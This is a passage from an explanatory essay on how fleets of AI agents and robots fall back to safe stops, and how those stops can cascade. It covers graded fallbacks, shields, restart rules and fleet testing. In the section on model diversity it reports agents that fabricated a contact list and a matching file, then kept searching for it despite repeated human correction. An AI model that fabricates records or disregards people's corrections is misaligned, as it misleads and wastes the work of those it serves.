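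A cap on how many agents may stop does the most harm when the danger is real. If 100 agents share 40 permits to stop, the other 60 have to continue. If each of those has an independent 5 per cent risk of doing serious harm, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will. That may be acceptable for agents that sort invoices. Keeping cars moving, however, spares other people a traffic jam by exposing passengers and pedestrians to a risk they never agreed to. An operator that overrides an agent's decision to stop should therefore be liable for the consequences.

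*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes settling such questions in advance through a contract for high-risk AI agents. The contract names an accountable role, an owner of the safe fallback, and the people who can veto. It also sets a deadline for human responses and covers queue length and reviewer workload. The proposal is a minimum specification, not deployed software.

A safer cap limits where agents stop instead of whether they stop. A city could allow one stopped robotaxi per junction and require others to halt before they enter it. Kröger and Brettin mention a related idea from earlier research, the "concerted" minimal risk manoeuvre, in which several vehicles coordinate to stop.

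### Fallbacks short of a full stop

Ten robots in a single-file corridor still make half their deliveries if they all slow to half speed, but they make none if the one in front stops. Tandon and colleagues point out that the minimal risk condition rests on the assumption that a vehicle is less likely to cause an accident if it moves less. A graded fallback puts several steps between normal operation and a halt, so fewer uncertain agents become obstacles.

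*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that works through such steps. If no normal plan passes its safety check, the system looks for a recovery manoeuvre that does. It carries out the manoeuvre while monitoring for new hazards, then checks whether normal driving can resume. If no manoeuvre passes, the system brakes. The braking doesn't have to pass the check, so this last resort has weaker safety assurance than the earlier steps.

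Another option is to switch to a simpler controller. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) combine a learned policy with a slower or less efficient one that provably reaches its goal and stays there. At each step, their software uses an estimate of the learned policy's future reward to choose between the two. They proved that, under stated assumptions, the combination also reaches the goal, and they tested it in four simulated tasks. The method does not prevent collisions. It also covers only one agent, so a proof that a robot will reach a loading bay may not hold if another robot is blocking the bay.

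*AEGIS* (2026) describes a robot that falls back on a stronger policy instead of a simpler one. A monitor watches the internal signals of a policy that uses little compute and passes only the steps that look likely to fail to one that uses more. This works well when robots run into difficulty separately, but if many do so at once for the same reason, they could overload the stronger policy. Suppose 1,000 robots share a server that can run it for 50 of them at a time. If each robot needs it 2 per cent of the time, about 20 use it at any moment. If a distribution shift raises each robot's need to 30 per cent of the time, about 300 need it at once and most have to wait, like robotaxis in a queue for remote assistance.

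In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a robot that has a problem first tries again, then asks another robot for help. If that fails, the fleet reassigns the job, and a human steps in only if reassignment fails too. Each level has a limit on time and on the number of attempts. If each of the three automatic levels solves half the problems that reach it, only one problem in eight reaches a human.

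A common cause can make all three automatic levels fail, because the other robots have the same difficulty. If every robot has the same time limits, the levels only delay the requests, which still reach the human staff all at once. Varying the limits would spread the requests out but would not reduce their number.

### Making agents less alike

Designers can also give agents different trigger thresholds. Suppose the light in a warehouse slowly fades, and all 1,000 robots have the same uncertainty score at any moment. With a shared threshold of 0.7, they all stop at once when the score passes 0.7. If the thresholds follow a bell curve around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 160 robots have stopped when the score reaches 0.65 and about 840 when it reaches 0.75, so the operator gets a warning and some time to act. If the lights fail suddenly and the score jumps to 0.9, nearly every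 robot stops either way.

Varied thresholds also cause more false alarms. On the ordinary evenings described earlier, when robots' scores differ, stops rise from about 11 to about 20 because some robots are now much more sensitive. In Watts's model, such sensitive agents also made cascades possible in more kinds of network.

Varied behaviour is also harder to predict. A firefighter who has seen one robotaxi drive through smoke can't assume that the next one will. Varying the threshold by location may be better than varying it at random, so that a car stops less readily in a junction or outside a fire station than beside an empty kerb. Other people can learn that pattern, and it follows from Chow's rule, because a stop in a junction does more harm.

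Giving agents different types of detector can prevent stops caused by a shared blind spot, which varying their thresholds can't do. For example, a camera and a laser scanner fail in different conditions. But engineers then have to test and maintain each type, and they may have to choose between using their best detector on every agent and using a mixture that includes weaker ones.

Using a variety of language models seems to offer limited protection. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report for the Australian government describes a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies organised an event together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents shared a false belief rather than withdrawing, but the belief spread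 through a mixed group.

### Spare capacity and the return to service

Reserve capacity limits knock-on stops by absorbing the work of agents that withdraw. The average number of stops is a poor guide to how much a fleet needs. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 robots, about 5 stop on most evenings and about 105 stop on one evening in twenty, for an average of 10. An operator planning from that average might keep 20 spares, which would be enough on nearly every ordinary evening. Covering almost every bad evening as well would take about 130 working spares. If the spares run the same software, about one in ten of them would also stop on a bad evening, so the operator would need about 145. Nearly all of them would be idle on 19 evenings out of 20.

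A planned reduction in work may be less disruptive than an unplanned one. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each person who reviews agents' actions. If requests exceed that maximum, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses those with low-priority work, or adds reviewers. Pausing agents is also a form of withdrawal, but the operator can choose which ones stop and where.

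Stopped agents also need rules for restarting. If an agent stops and restarts at the same score, it may keep switching between the two when its score is close to that threshold. A lower restart threshold, such as 0.6 for a robot that stops at 0.7, prevents most of this switching but keeps the robot idle for longer.

Operators should also restart fleets in groups, for the same reason that Facebook restored its services gradually. Suppose an operator restarts 20 robots out of 1,000 and none of them stops again. At a 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate of repeat stops could still be as high as 14 per cent, or about 140 robots across the fleet. If the operator restarts 100 robots and none stops again, that limit falls to about 3 per cent. These limits are valid only if the test robots face the same conditions as the rest, so they shouldn't all come from the best-lit areas.

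### Agents that rely on each other's promises

The measures so far make cascades less likely but don't rule them out. A stronger approach is to prove that the agents' rules are safe in combination. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with *shields*. A shield is a set of permitted actions for each situation, computed in advance by engineers. The agent may take any permitted action, because each one always leaves it able to stay safe.

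One of their simulated examples is a line of cars that must each stay less than 200 metres behind the car in front without hitting it. No shield based only on a car's own behaviour can guarantee this for a car in the middle, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to control its distance from the one ahead.

The solution is to let each shield rely on a guarantee about another car's behavior. The last car's shield guarantees that it will never hit the car in front, which it can do without help. The next car's shield relies on that guarantee and provides the same one to the car ahead, and so on up the line. This order prevents circular reasoning, in which two agents' guarantees depend on each other and neither has an independent basis. The cars don't need to communicate while driving.

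Computing the shields separately is also much faster. For three cars and a maximum gap of only 50 metres, a single joint shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the separate ones took 3 seconds.

The promises also help with training. When agents learn together, each one's changing behaviour shifts the distribution of situations the others face. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by training the cars one at a time, starting at the front. The front cars can ignore those behind because the shields ensure that the cars behind won't hit them. Brorholt and colleagues proved that each agent then sees the same distribution of situations in training as it will see once all the others have their final policies.

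The proof requires that the agents' dependencies contain no loops. It also covers only shifts caused by other agents, so rain or a power cut can still put every car in conditions it wasn't trained for.

In simulations with ten cars, where larger gaps added to a penalty, this method reduced the total penalty from about 72,000 for random permitted actions to about 26,000. A standard learning method without shields reached about 17,000 in its best run, but only by making the cars drive so close together that they risked a crash.

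### When a fallback breaks a promise

A shield protects an agent only if the others behave as its designers assumed. In the simulated line, no car brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres apart. That gap is enough while both keep to the braking limit. Then the front car's software encounters something unfamiliar and makes an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. The car stops after 25 metres. The car behind takes a second to react and then brakes at the assumed limit, so it needs 120 metres to stop and hits the front car.

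The second car could also brake harder, but that puts the third car in the same position. Emergency stops then spread down the line, and any of them could end in a collision.

Engineers could include the emergency stop when they compute the shields. The cars would then have to stay at least 95 metres apart at that speed if followers still brake gently. The guarantee would cover the fallback, but the road would carry far fewer cars.

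A fallback that seems cautious can also break a guarantee that other agents rely on. In Brorholt and colleagues' other example, ten units of a chemical plant pass liquid to one another. Each can close its own inputs but can't stop the flow out to the next unit, and most rely on the units upstream not to run dry. If an uncertain unit closes its inputs, a full 50-litre tank with one outlet empties in about 19 seconds, and the next unit may then run short.

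Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, check a set of promises together, so agents can safely rely on each other in a circle. In one of their six test environments, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. It can cross once the other two promise to stay on their plates. Without those promises it could never enter a doorway, because either of them might walk away.

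The safe fallback depends on what an agent has promised. An agent that has promised to stay on its plate keeps that promise if it freezes when uncertain, but it could trap the runner if it retreats to a charging point. Adalat and colleagues' proof lets agents change promises only between runs, so it does not cover an agent that has to leave its plate during a run.

One remedy would be a weaker promise that an agent can keep even while it withdraws. For example, it could promise to stay on the plate for 20 seconds after announcing that it has to leave. The runner would then enter a doorway only if it could get back within 20 seconds.

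Connected cars need similar rules. *When Cooperation Should End* (2026) studies cars that agree on a joint manoeuvre, such as a lane change. If one ends the agreement early or time runs out, both resume broadcasting their plans for the next few seconds. This keeps each car informed of the other's plans, but a car already halfway into the next lane still needs room to finish or turn back.

### Checking that everyone can stop together

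Robots that can each stop safely alone may collide if they all stop at once. Suppose two robots are moving at 4 metres per second, 1.5 metres apart. The one in front can stop in 2 metres, but the heavier one behind needs 4, so they collide even though both brake as designed.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, prevent this by checking the stopping paths of each pair together. Each robot then takes an action somewhere between the one it wants and full braking:

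action = braking + λ × (desired action − braking).

When λ is 1, the robot carries out its planned action, and when λ is 0, it brakes fully. The software uses the largest λ it finds that still leaves every robot in the group able to stop without coming too close to another. This is a graded fallback with a safety proof. Kim and colleagues tested it with up to 30 simulated robots and with five real ones of different types.

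All the robots in a group share the same λ. A group includes every robot linked to the others through a chain of close encounters, so one pair in a difficult encounter can slow the whole group. In a crowded warehouse, a group could include most of the fleet.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) applies a similar check to cars. Before each step, every car makes sure that all the cars could still brake to a stop along their routes without colliding. To ensure this, each car changes its own action as little as possible, using one broadcast of every car's position, speed and route.

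In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, the method prevented every collision and needed full braking far less often than existing methods did. In a test based on recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the median journey was 14 per cent shorter than the human drivers', again without a collision.

The guarantee requires reliable communication without delay, which may be missing in the kind of emergency that makes many cars withdraw. It also doesn't ensure that the cars stop somewhere useful. Cars that brake along their routes stop in the road, so a fleet could satisfy the guarantee and still block a roundabout.

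### Testing a whole fleet

Developers usually test one agent under many conditions, but to find cascades they need to apply the same condition to many agents at once. They could run this test in simulation first, and then with a small part of a real fleet in a closed area.

1. Expose each agent to the shift alone, with a human helper always available, and count how many stop.
2. Expose all the agents to the same shift together, with the normal number of helpers.
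3. Remove the shift and watch how the fleet recovers.
4. Repeat with stronger shifts, with communication switched off, and with part of the fleet already stopped.

The last variation would reveal the feedback loop described earlier, in which stopped robots made the surroundings look stranger to the rest.

| What to measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Stops when agents face the shift alone and together | How many stops other agents caused |
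| Largest share of the fleet stopped at once | Whether enough agents remain for essential work |
| Where agents stop and for how long | How much they obstruct others |
| Waiting time for human help | When the staff can no longer keep up |
| Agents that continued when they should have stopped | Whether the fleet is too bold |
| Repeat stops and time to full recovery | Whether the failure outlasts its cause |

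The measure of boldness is essential because a fleet that never stopped would score well on all the other measures. Measuring boldness requires some test conditions in which stopping is clearly right.

Designers have to consider the number and length of stops together. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) cites a definition under which whether a stopped position is acceptable depends on the risk of the place, how often vehicles stop, and how quickly they recover. If a fleet makes 200 stops an hour and each lasts 3 minutes, on average 10 vehicles are stopped at any moment. If a shift in conditions raises this to 2,000 stops an hour of 15 minutes each, the average rises to 500, which is fifty times as many obstacles from ten times as many stops, because each stop also lasts five times as long.

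A few test runs without a cascade prove little, because large cascades can be very rare, as they were in some of Watts's simulations. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of runs end in a cascade, developers need about 300 runs without one. Simulation makes that many runs practical for robots, but Reid and colleagues warn that repeated tests of many language-model agents can become too expensive.

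Human helpers should take part in at least some of the runs. Reid and colleagues recommend putting known errors into the cases that reviewers handle and measuring how many they catch under their normal workload. In a fleet test, the same method would show whether helpers start approving requests without checking them properly once the queue grows.

### How the Australian report compares

Reid and colleagues offer a range of optional controls, several of which match the measures above. They suggest mixing models, limiting reviewers' workloads, and starting tests with a few agents in a closed environment. They also recommend introducing faults, such as an unavailable sub-agent or a delayed message, to see whether the whole system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. It would be useful to also test a change in conditions that affects every agent at once, because testing a fault in one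 place doesn't show how many agents would stop for the same reason.

Their advice differs most in treating stopping mainly as a remedy. They recommend circuit breakers that slow or pause agents when many act in the same way. They also recommend that shutting down a coordinating agent should shut down the sub-agents it started, so that none keeps running without supervision. This is sensible, but it deliberately makes one stop cause others. A sub-agent that is halfway through a payment, or holds a file that other agents need, should finish or undo its work before it stops.

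They also want some circuit breakers to have secret trigger conditions, so that agents competing for a shared resource can't exploit them. Secrecy makes sense among rivals, but agents in a cooperative fleet need to know in advance what will make their neighbours stop, so they can plan for it.

Tests are harder when the agents belong to different companies, because no company can inspect the others' software. Reid and colleagues recommend shared test environments and mandatory joint tests. A company without access to these can simulate the other companies' agents, but the results are less reliable because they depend on its guesses about how those agents behave. If two robotaxi companies operate on the same streets, for example, the city could make a joint test a condition of their permits.

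Designers also lack data from real failures. Reid and colleagues note that public records mostly contain dramatic incidents, while organisations keep the subtler ones private. Organisations are therefore unlikely to publish records of small groups of needless stops that clear within minutes, although these would be the best evidence of how often agents stop together.
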